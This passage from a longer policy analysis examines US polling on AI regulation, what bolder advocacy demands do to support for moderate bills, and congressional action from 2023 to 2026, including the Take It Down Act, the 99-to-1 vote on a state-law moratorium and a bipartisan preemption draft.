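The AI Policy Institute's survey is the most useful for testing the sceptics' case, because the institute asked one sample about federal oversight in eight different ways. Support ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78 percent for mandatory standards over no regulation. That 19-point gap is about as wide as the gap across all the sponsors in the table.

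When the institute asked only whether people supported a formal review before release, 65 percent did and 19 percent didn't. When it made them choose between required and voluntary review, 65 percent chose required and 22 percent chose voluntary. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that people support oversight only because nobody has mentioned another option.

The survey could have offered stronger alternatives, though. The institute says most of its choices "paired each option against its strongest objection", but its no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Few serious opponents of AI bills want that. They would more likely argue that existing laws on fraud, negligence and product safety already cover most harms, or that government should wait until it understands the problem. The survey doesn't show how mandatory standards would fare against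 either argument.

Support for a ban is much less stable:

| The choice | Result |
|---|---|
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
| Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% for standards |
| No local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% to 21% for no data centres |
| Local data centres with AI rules, or no data centres | 47% to 38% for data centres with rules |

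The share of voters who preferred a ban on more powerful AI fell from 63 percent to 21 percent when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. Advocates and opponents of a pause could therefore each truthfully cite a figure that supports their side.

The same results weaken the argument that voters are too divided over remedies for any law to have a majority. Mandatory standards beat both a ban and no regulation, so voters are not split like the 70 imaginary senators, among whom no proposal could win. But "mandatory standards" covers many possible bills. The survey described rules that would prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, but it left out how they would do this, which a real bill would have to specify.

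Conclusions about public support for preemption can depend heavily on how the answers are grouped. Only 16 percent of voters would bar states from regulating AI, 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 50 percent would let them regulate until Congress passes a federal law. The institute adds the last two groups and reports that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. A supporter of a national standard could instead add the 16 and the 50, and claim that 66 percent would accept federal rules replacing state ones once Congress had acted. Some of the 50 percent might object to that, particularly if the federal law were weak, but nobody asked them. The polls are clear evidence that the public opposes stopping the states before any federal rules exist, but they don't show what it would think of a serious federal law that also overrode the states.

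### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Most of these polls don't measure salience. To do that, pollsters have to make AI compete with other issues.

Navigator asks people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. No other issue grew as much over the year, and AI drew level with crime and taxes. It remained far behind inflation and the cost of living (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and health care (41 percent). Ten of the 14 points came after August, when Coxon's resignation was in the news, so the rise could fade as concern did after 2023.

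Gallup's test is harder. Every month it asks people, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup 2026). It offers no list, so respondents have to think of AI themselves. In autumn 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, computers and technology together got 1 percent, and AI had no category of its own. This is compatible with Navigator's 21 percent, since many people can rank AI as their fifth most important issue even if hardly anyone ranks it first. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad 2026) found that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities.

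AI ranks low among voters' concerns even when campaigners do the polling. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll for an organisation that Alex Bores started after an unsuccessful run for Congress in which the AI industry opposed him. Half the voters said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among the 13 issues voters said they cared about.

Elmore wrote that Americans rank danger from AI above abortion and guns, which is surprising given these low rankings. Her claim closely matches a Gizmodo article, which reported that AI had risen faster than any other issue in a survey and had passed guns, abortion, climate change, child care and gas prices. The same article says AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues. So her claim is accurate about the order of issues in that survey, but it mostly shows how low guns and abortion ranked. Elmore also described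 the result as a ranking of danger, when the survey ranked AI as an issue, which could include jobs and electricity bills.

Other surveys only partly support the claim:

| Survey | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, December 2025 | Name issues for the government to work on | 4% name abortion or women's rights, down from 16% a year earlier |
| Survey in Gizmodo | Importance of 39 issues | AI 29th, above guns and abortion |
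| Gallup, autumn 2026 | Name the most important problem | Computers and technology 1%, abortion 1%, guns no mentions |

The figures in AP-NORC's *2026: The public's priorities and expectations* suggest that AI overtook abortion as a public priority partly because abortion became less of one. In Gallup's results the two were tied at about ten people each in a sample of 1,000, too few to rank them. An average ranking can also hide the people who matter most to a politician, such as the committed minority who vote based on gun policy.

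Personal experience could raise AI's salience. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. But far more Americans, 70 percent, told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would reduce job opportunities in general. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues describe the same gap in earlier surveys, where people consistently expected AI to harm other people's jobs more than their own.

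### How far the parties differ

Majorities of both parties want more regulation, but the gap between the parties varies a lot from poll to poll. USC found that 86 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans thought the government did too little. Navigator found that 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the gap on mandatory standards was only five points, with 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans in favor. Republicans in that survey were slightly more supportive than Democrats of a formal review before release, and clearly more supportive of export controls and national-security testing.

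One possible reason is that a question about what "the government" is doing invites Democrats to criticise a Republican president. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, supports this. When asked to prioritise safety or innovation in AI, 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans chose safety. But only 4 percent of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, compared with 40 percent of Republicans. Another 42 percent of Republicans weren't sure, so many of them have yet to connect AI policy with their party. If Trump and other Republican leaders keep attacking AI regulation, some of those voters may start to oppose it too.

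Neither party has a secure advantage on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a New York Times/Siena poll from September in which 42 percent of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more. The gap is within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. They were ahead by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and behind by 32 among those under 30. A week later, Rasmussen reported that Democrats had a "significant advantage". A likely explanation for the disagreement is that few voters have a firm view.

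### Does Congress follow the public's attention?

Even vague public concern might matter if it made Congress pay attention. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested this using 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keywords to classify each item as being about innovation and the economy, ethics, or competition with other countries, and an item could fall into more than one category.

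Schiff then estimated how many extra posts Congress made in weeks when the public posted one standard deviation more than usual. Standard deviation is a common measure of how much a figure typically varies.

| Topic of the posts | Congress's weekly average | Extra posts by Congress | Increase | Probability of a result this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
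| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The reverse effect was small, with the public posting only about 2 percent more when Congress posted more about AI. A second model, which predicted each week's attention from the previous two weeks of public, congressional and newspaper attention, gave similar results. Public attention explained 9 to 10 percent of the variation in how much Congress discussed AI.

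So the public seemed to lead Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but Schiff found no reliable effect for ethics. Still, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI posts to about half over the three years, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8. Members of Congress probably got their interest in ethics from experts, journalists or campaign groups.

The 13 percent effect for ethics could easily be chance, but that doesn't show there was no effect. Congress posted about ethics only about twice a week, so Schiff could have missed a real one, and he notes that the public might have some influence here. He also cautions that none of the results prove cause, because a news event could prompt both groups to post in the same week. The people who used #AI in 2018 were not typical voters, and the data end three years before ChatGPT. Even the largest effect was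 only one or two extra posts a week from all of Congress.

### What legislators think their voters want

Politicians' own sense of public opinion may be less accurate than the polls that sceptics say exaggerate demand. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014 to estimate their constituents' views on nine issues, then compared the guesses with estimates from polls. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were much more conservative than they really were, and Republicans were further off than Democrats.

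Broockman and Skovron think politicians misjudge public opinion partly because of who contacts them. Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators in those years, particularly Republican legislators, so a politician who judged opinion from letters and phone calls would hear from an unrepresentative sample. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues later found that senior congressional staff also misjudged constituents' opinions, and that staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information misjudged them more.

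If the same bias applies to AI, a Republican legislator may assume that local voters dislike regulation when most of them want more. The legislator would then wrongly treat AI bills as outside the Overton window. But the study didn't cover AI, and legislators who hear constantly about data centres could now be overestimating support for regulation.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6 percent included AI or data centres, while 93 percent included inflation and the cost of living. Staff of the two parties hardly differed on AI. They were probably right at the time, since few voters ranked AI even among their top five issues. But AI's salience had risen a lot by October, so staff who still held that view then would have been out of date.

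### What better surveys would ask

The polls show that most Americans, including most Republicans, would rather have some binding oversight of AI than none. Sceptics are wrong to attribute this to loaded questions, but they are right that we can't infer from it that a majority supports a particular bill or that voters would punish anyone who opposed it. If support for an AI measure fell as far during a ballot campaign as support for background checks did in Maine, the 76 percent support that USC found would drop to about 41 percent.

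Better surveys would start with the text of an actual bill. Pollsters could tell people which companies it covers, who does the testing and what happens to a developer that fails, then give the best case from each side and a price, such as $2 or $20 a month added to a subscription. Varying the price at random would show when support falls below half. Asking the same people again a month later would show how many had a real opinion. If a third of supporters switched sides with no news to explain it, legislators would have reason to discount the first answer.

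In January 2024 the AI Policy Institute found that 76 percent of voters would prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI, but this doesn't show how much AI affects votes, because real candidates also have parties and positions on taxes. A conjoint experiment can measure that effect by having each respondent choose between two invented candidates whose party and policies the researcher has assigned at random. Suppose candidates who back mandatory AI testing win 51 percent of these contests and those who oppose it win 49 percent, while sharing the respondent's party raises a candidate's chances by 30 points. Backing testing rather than opposing it would then raise a candidate's chances by only two points, even if three-quarters of respondents supported testing. Politicians still couldn't safely ignore AI, because two points could decide a close race.

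Researchers could ask each legislator to guess how their own voters would answer the same questions. If legislators guessed 45 percent support for a bill that 65 percent of their voters wanted after hearing both sides, advocates could make a lot of progress just by showing them the results. If legislators guessed correctly and still voted no, more polling would not help.

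## Whether bolder demands make moderate AI laws easier to pass

People who campaign for AI laws disagree about how much to ask for. Some ask for a pause or a ban, partly because they think mandatory testing will seem modest by comparison. Others would ask only for testing, because they fear that talk of a ban will discredit everyone who wants AI regulated, or turn one party against AI regulation altogether. Soares and Elmore want drastic measures because they think these are necessary, so for them any help to milder bills is a side effect.

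In *tlevin's shortform*, tlevin argues for small requests and thinks AI policy people rely too heavily on the Overton window. In tlevin's view, radical proposals risk "poisoning the well" by making advocates and their allies look unreasonable, while small reforms work like a ratchet, because each is hard to reverse and makes the next request smaller. tlevin's example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required reports on the most powerful models and gave officials practice in using the reports. President Trump reversed this step by revoking the order in January 2025, although the government's AI safety institute survived under a new name.

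Another advocate replied that roughly 20 to 40 policymakers had answered questions about what annoyed them in meetings, and none had complained of radical ideas. They were more bothered by visitors who didn't understand how laws get made. (They may also have been too polite to criticise radical ideas in front of someone who held them.)

The same bold proposal can both help and hurt more moderate ones. In a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. tlevin has heard people cite the airstrike proposal in ways that made milder ideas sound reasonable, and also as proof that people worried about AI want to do crazy things. Psychologists call the first reaction contrast and the second assimilation, and experiments can show which is stronger.

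### How an extreme option changes a comparison

In six survey experiments published in 2017 as *Centrist by Comparison*, the political scientist Gabor Simonovits showed Americans a mainstream liberal policy and a mainstream conservative one on the same issue. Some of them, chosen at random, also saw a more extreme option. The extreme option made the mainstream policy on its own side look more centrist, and support for that policy rose.

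Simonovits found no sign that people's own positions on the issues had moved. They had only changed their minds about where the mainstream policy stood. He measured how close a person felt to one policy compared with the other:

*relative closeness = (distance to the other policy) − (distance to this policy)*

Suppose a voter's ideal amount of AI regulation is 50 on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a complete ban). The voter places a voluntary code at 42 and a mandatory testing bill at 60. The code is 8 points from the voter's ideal and the bill is 10 points away, so the bill's relative closeness is 8 − 10 = −2 and the voter prefers the code. Then the voter hears about a campaign for a complete ban and now places the testing bill at 56. The bill's relative closeness becomes 8 − 6 = 2, and the voter switches to the bill, though their ideal is still 50.

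A second voter wants regulation at 30. This voter also comes to see the testing bill as a 56 rather than a 60, but the code at 42 is still much closer to what they want. The bill looks more moderate to both voters but gains the support of only one. So when advocates report that a pause campaign has made testing "sound reasonable," they have not shown that more people want it.

The effect varied between samples. Volunteers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, included too many liberals and may have read more attentively than most people. Opponents of regulation can use the same tactic. Before the 2016 election, Reason's *How Political Extremism Sways Presidential Elections and Public Policy* raised the worry that Donald Trump's more extreme positions would make other illiberal policies look mainstream. Similarly, a proposal to forbid all AI rules could make a very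 weak law look like a fair compromise.

### Radical groups and their moderate allies

Simonovits studied policies, but campaigns also involve groups that voters may like or dislike. The radical flank effect is the change that a movement's more extreme members cause in support for its moderates. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this effect in two experiments that examined a group's demands separately from its behavior.

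In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. The description of the first group varied between readers. The group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals, and it either held peaceful marches or blocked offices, threw blood over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate and peaceful. The second experiment had 1,656 participants and used climate groups. Here the radical tactics were damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars, and the radical agenda was to end all fossil fuel use within a year.

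| How people rated the moderate group | Other group peaceful | Other group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: how radical its tactics seemed (7-point scale) | 2.28 | 2.15 |
| Animal rights: support (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: how radical its tactics seemed (100-point scale) | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Climate: support (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: willingness to act for it (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

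One group's radical tactics slightly raised support for the moderate group in both experiments, by about a seventh of a standard deviation. The tactics also reduced the radical group's own support, which fell by 0.95 points in the animal rights experiment, roughly four times what the moderate group gained.

The tactics caused the gain, while a radical agenda made no reliable difference to support for the moderates in either experiment. This weakens the case that a pause campaign would help a testing bill, because such a campaign usually combines a radical agenda with lawful methods such as petitions and marches. The closest match in the climate experiment is the participants who read about a peaceful first group. Their support for the moderates averaged 70.2 when that group wanted to end fossil fuels within a year and 68.4 when it wanted a 15-year phase-out for cars and heating, a difference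 that could easily be due to chance.

Simpson and colleagues also asked about the wider cause. Radical tactics did not change people's answers about animal rights in general, and did not lower support for climate policies. That is reassuring for moderates, but it also means a group became more popular without any sign that its policies did. The researchers warn that their design makes people more likely to contrast the two groups, because participants read about one soon after the other and nobody tried to link them. Opponents of an AI bill would try to make that link, perhaps by putting a protester's "ban superintelligence" placard in an advertisement against a bill that only requires testing.

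Later results are mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the one on a British dispute about university catering (485 people), but only lowered support for the radicals in the one on American protests against fracking (455 people). The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six earlier experiments by Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. So the behaviour most likely to help a moderate group can also damage that group's wider movement.

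Politicians who make bold demands also risk losing support. *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens’ Preferences* reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,006 people in the United States and 1,999 in Israel chose between invented candidates. Taking extreme positions or speaking dogmatically reduced a candidate's support by 16 percentage points on average, and voters penalized candidates of their own party too. Voters may not consider a pause on AI extreme, given how many tell pollsters they would accept one. If they do, campaign groups risk less than senators by asking for it.

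### Which AI harms make people act

Advocates also have to choose which danger to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise the public. They want campaigners to talk about harms people can picture in their own lives, such as losing a job or a child becoming attached to a chatbot. Public pressure over these harms could make AI a higher political priority and create demand for broader safety laws.

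Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a warning that AI could rapidly improve itself sounds unreal. They also engage poorly with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. All three reasons come from research on other subjects. The 1983 television film *The Day After* is an apparent counterexample, because it stirred public concern by showing a nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War.

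In a test of messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise, and those about existential risk came last in every demographic group.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, reached a similar result in a preregistered trial in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that these scores compare the harms with one another and aren't percentages of people. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a promise to act.

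Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's trial. People were also more willing to act on harms already happening and on harms to people they felt responsible for. But the lab did not assign anger at random, so campaigners can't be sure that making people angrier would make more of them act.

The two studies had similar results for extinction but not for jobs, which came near the top in one and well below the environment in the other. The order may depend on the news. Social Change Lab saw anger about child safety surge in participants' written answers in the week when the chatbot Grok was in the headlines for making sexual images of real people. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, had also acknowledged that messages that work in a controlled setting might not work in a real campaign.

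Outside experiments, the contrast can look large, though marching through London takes far more effort than signing a petition. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Both studies also came before September 2026, when Coxon's resignation post drew its huge audience. Those views don't show that people will vote or donate, but it is no longer safe to say that the public ignores such warnings.

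Legislators may also respond differently from the public. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argues that most policymakers have never heard the case about superintelligence and extinction, so advocates should tell them plainly and worry less about seeming respectable. Alfour devised the campaign plan of ControlAI, whose small team got more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. An argument that brings few people onto the streets may still persuade a politician in a half-hour meeting. But publicly backing safety measures is much easier than voting for a particular bill against the government's wishes.

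Some people in AI safety have worried that talk of jobs and household bills would crowd extinction out of legislation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that these everyday problems may instead be what gets legislators to consider extinction at all. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the opposite fear, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. This is reassuring about voters, but a committee with limited time may still choose the easier bill.

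Companies can answer concrete messages with concrete messages of their own. The environment was the best subject for mobilising people in Social Change Lab's trial, but *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found in a representative sample of 2,142 Americans that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation.

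### The argument over SB 1047

Advocates still argue about California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier model safety that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Soares thinks it was too modest. In the discussion under his essay on courage, he wrote that a bill built around measures like annual safety reports implied that such reports could largely solve the problem and that nobody could mention AI killing everyone and be taken seriously. He would have written the bill to target extinction explicitly, with rules to match. He recalled thinking at the time that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he said this might be hindsight.

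A critic in the same discussion replied that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack. The critic couldn't see who would have switched to supporting the bill because it was stricter, since the companies and investors who lobbied against it certainly wouldn't have. The critic also thought that the Overton window in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. If so, neither bold nor careful advocates can take much credit for the shift.

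The opposite complaint is that SB 1047, though modest, turned leading politicians against regulation. Soares partly accepts this too. He suggests that the bill may have led Ted Cruz and JD Vance to oppose what they saw as rules for an ordinary young industry, and made Newsom and Nancy Pelosi less willing to do much. The bill's supporters might as well have asked for more if any bill would have provoked these politicians, but should have asked for less if its particular requirements did.

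Nobody has shown that SB 1047 changed these politicians' minds. To do so, someone would have to find that Cruz or Vance was friendlier to AI regulation before the bill appeared in February 2024, and rule out other reasons for a Republican to oppose regulation, such as competition with China. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a narrower frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. The first bill may have helped the second pass by making it look mild, but narrower bills tend to pass more easily anyway, and the sponsor had a year to answer Newsom's objections.

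### How AI becomes a party issue

Bold demands could do lasting damage if they turned AI into a party issue, because a federal law would normally need votes from both parties. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and traced AI laws through three legislatures.

The legislators mostly agreed about the problem. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. They split over the tools. Formal regulation was the choice of 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans, while most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Only about 2 percent of the legislators who received the survey answered it, and ChatGPT did not yet exist, so these figures say little about opinion in 2026. The laws are more revealing:

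| Law | Main requirement | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Let the public inspect software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Tell job applicants, and get their consent, when AI reviews video interviews | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Report applicants' race where AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Some Republicans against |
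| Colorado, 2021 | Make insurers test their own systems for discrimination | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | Pause new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Republicans divided |

Colorado's pause was the strictest of these measures, yet it won more Republican votes than a rule requiring insurers to test themselves. The insurance bill set civil rights and consumer groups against insurers and chambers of commerce, and legislators took their usual sides. Six academics testified for the facial recognition bill, and only two industry witnesses opposed it. Idaho's bill won unanimous support only after its sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and relied on transparency alone. Judging by these cases, a bill is more likely to split the parties when it involves a long-standing dispute, such as race or the regulation of business, than when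 it makes strong demands.

A pause on frontier AI therefore need not become a partisan cause. Concrete harms could even be more likely to divide the parties, which already disagree about the environment. In the survey, more Democrats (30 percent) than Republicans (18 percent) thought that the risks of automating jobs outweighed the benefits. Child safety seems less likely to divide them. This is a guess based on a few state laws, though, and local opposition to data centres has so far crossed party lines.

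The same research weakens the case for small steps. Jacobson and colleagues call some of the early agreement a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a disclosure rule because it gives AI a kind of official approval and heads off stricter laws, while Democrats accept it as a first step toward more regulation. In Illinois the follow-up law came two years later, and some Republicans voted against it.

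Jacobson and colleagues looked only at laws that passed, so they could not tell how many bills failed because of partisanship. They also didn't compare states with and without demands for a ban.

### Measuring votes instead of impressions

None of these studies tested whether a bold demand changed a legislator's vote on a moderate bill. The AI Policy Institute's survey found that voters preferred mandatory standards to both no regulation and a ban, but it did not test whether hearing about the ban first made standards more popular.

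A better experiment would use the text of a real testing bill. A random half of the participants would read a news story about a campaign to ban superintelligence, and a week later everyone would say whether they supported the bill. Half of each group would also see an opponent's advertisement calling the bill a first step towards the ban. If support rose without the advertisement and fell with it, the contrast effect would be real, but opponents could easily cancel it. Reliably detecting a rise in support from 60 to 63 percent would take about 4,000 people in each of the four groups, far more than any of the experiments above had.

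Legislators are harder to study, but groups that already lobby statehouses could run an experiment. They could choose at random which legislators hear from a pause campaigner before a moderate group visits, then record who sponsors and votes for the moderate group's bill. Legislators talk to one another, which would make the comparison less reliable. Randomising whole legislatures would avoid that problem, but with only 50 states, researchers would need several years of bills to detect a small or moderate effect.

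## What Congress did as public concern grew, 2023 to 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law requiring companies to test frontier models or hold back dangerous ones. Its annual defence acts set rules for the Pentagon's use of AI, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 dealt with sexual images, including AI fakes. Public concern grew over the same years. In August 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 38 percent eight months earlier. By October 2026, as the USC poll showed, most also thought the government was doing too little to regulate it.

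### Reports and promises, 2023 and 2024

President Biden acted before Congress did. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised him they would test their models, and in October he issued an executive order requiring reports on the most powerful ones. The administration then asked Congress to develop its own policies, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

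Congress mostly produced reports. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, set up a bipartisan group that in 2024 recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little came of it. A bipartisan House task force published its own report that year. Party leaders showed little interest in such efforts, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

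Low salience is probably enough to explain why Congress delayed, since few voters would have noticed that a report had led nowhere. Lobbying may also have played a part, but hardly any frontier AI bill got far enough for companies to need to stop it. The delay mattered because Congress had not written Biden's reporting rule into law, so President Trump could revoke it on his first day back in office.

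### Why the Take It Down Act passed

In 2023 a classmate used an AI app to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and shared them on Snapchat. The pictures stayed up for months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator, then sponsored the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI, and requires websites to remove such an image within 48 hours of the victim's request.

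The Senate passed the bill in February 2025 by unanimous consent, meaning no senator objected. The House followed by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May. Even this bill took two attempts. The Senate had first passed it in December 2024, but that Congress ended before the House voted on it.

Bills on frontier AI differ from it in several ways:

| | Take It Down Act | Frontier AI bills |
|---|---|---|
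| Victims | Identifiable people, many of them teenage girls, who had already suffered | Mostly people who might suffer in a future disaster |
| Cost to industry | Handling complaints and removing images | Tests, audits and perhaps delayed or blocked releases |
| Remedy | Punish the publisher and remove the image | Sponsors want different things, from disclosure to a ban |
| State laws | No fight over them | A long fight over whether to override them |

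A single success can't show which difference mattered most. Meta, Google and Snap endorsed the act, which fits the view that bills pass when the affected companies accept them. The act also had organised opponents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that websites would take down lawful material to be safe, but only two House members voted no. Voters had not been clamouring for this bill, so high salience doesn't seem necessary when nobody powerful objects.

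### The Senate vote of 99 to 1

Meanwhile, in May 2025, House Republicans surprised people who follow the industry by adding a clause to Trump's tax bill that would have barred states and localities from regulating AI for ten years (Fortune, 2025). The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, distinguishes this kind of moratorium from a law that replaces state rules with federal ones. A moratorium temporarily suspends the states' power to regulate and need not create any federal rules.

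The House passed the tax bill by 215 votes to 214 with the moratorium in it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

Republicans used the tax bill because the filibuster doesn't apply to it, so their 53 senators could pass it without any Democrats. But under the Byrd Rule, every clause in such a bill must have a real effect on spending or revenue. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, told reporters he didn't know whether the moratorium would qualify. Cruz's committee therefore tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband, so that a state could lose funds by regulating AI. This gave senators from rural states a new reason to dislike the moratorium.

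Many others objected for different reasons. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress against the moratorium, according to *99 to 1* in AZ AI Agenda, a newsletter about AI policy in Arizona. Seventeen Republican governors wrote too. The Brennan Center objected in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop States from Regulating AI* (2025) that Congress had no plan to replace the state rules with federal protections. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for artists and children, withdrew from the deal a day later, and proposed removing the moratorium clause.

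In the early hours of July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

The 99 votes against the moratorium greatly exaggerate how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. Cruz voted with the 99, though he had championed the moratorium and kept trying to override state laws afterwards. Once the clause was certain to lose, a vote for it would have achieved nothing. Jackson (2025), in *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence?*, remarks that a survey of the 99 "might uncover 99 different reasons for their votes". The Center for American Progress attributes the defeat to how the sponsors drafted the clause to fit the budget rules, and does not think almost every senator opposes a ban on state AI laws. AZ AI Agenda suspected that the sponsors had never expected to win, but Republican leaders soon tried again, which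 suggests otherwise.

Senate rules also made the moratorium much easier to remove than a safety law would be to pass. If all 100 senators vote, the numbers are:

| What senators are trying to do | Votes to succeed | Votes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill by unanimous consent | No objections | 1 |
| Pass an ordinary bill | 60 to end debate | 41 |
| Keep a clause that breaks the Byrd Rule | 60 | 41 |
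| Remove a clause from a budget bill | 51 | 50, unless the vice president breaks the tie |
| Override a president's veto | 67 | 34 |

The 47 Democrats and independents needed only four Republicans to remove the clause, and the senators who voted to remove it didn't have to agree on anything else. A senator who wanted to protect musicians could vote with one who wanted rules on discrimination and one who thought Washington should leave states alone. To pass a safety law, they would all have had to accept the same text.

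The largest technology companies had wanted uniform, light rules, so this was a defeat for them, and it counts against the view that industry usually gets its way. But their opponents were also organised, and included governors and attorneys general, who have lawyers and easy access to senators. Most of the public probably agreed with the result, judging by the AI Policy Institute's later survey. Few people are likely to have followed an overnight series of votes on a tax bill, though, and state officials probably influenced the result more than public pressure did.

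### Later attempts to override state laws

In November 2025, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, according to the blog of the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group (WLF, 2026). Republican leaders considered putting a moratorium in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but dropped the idea in December, according to Beecher Local's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* (2025). Whittaker's *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead* reports that many members of Congress from Republican states didn't want to override the technology rules their states were writing.

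Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order set up a Justice Department group to sue states over their AI laws and put some of their broadband money at risk. Because a president can't repeal a state law, he also told two advisers to recommend a federal framework, as FGS Global (2025) reported. The administration sent Congress its framework in March 2026. According to ArcaMax, the administration asked for faster data centre permits, no "open-ended" liability for AI companies, and limits on state regulation. Three months later, WLF concluded that overriding state laws would still take a compromise between the parties.

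Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish how they judge whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They would also have to explain how they handle models that might evade oversight inside the company.

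A developer that broke the safety requirements could owe up to $1 million a day. At that maximum, a year-long violation would cost a company at the revenue threshold 73 percent of its annual revenue, but a company with $50 billion in revenue less than 1 percent.

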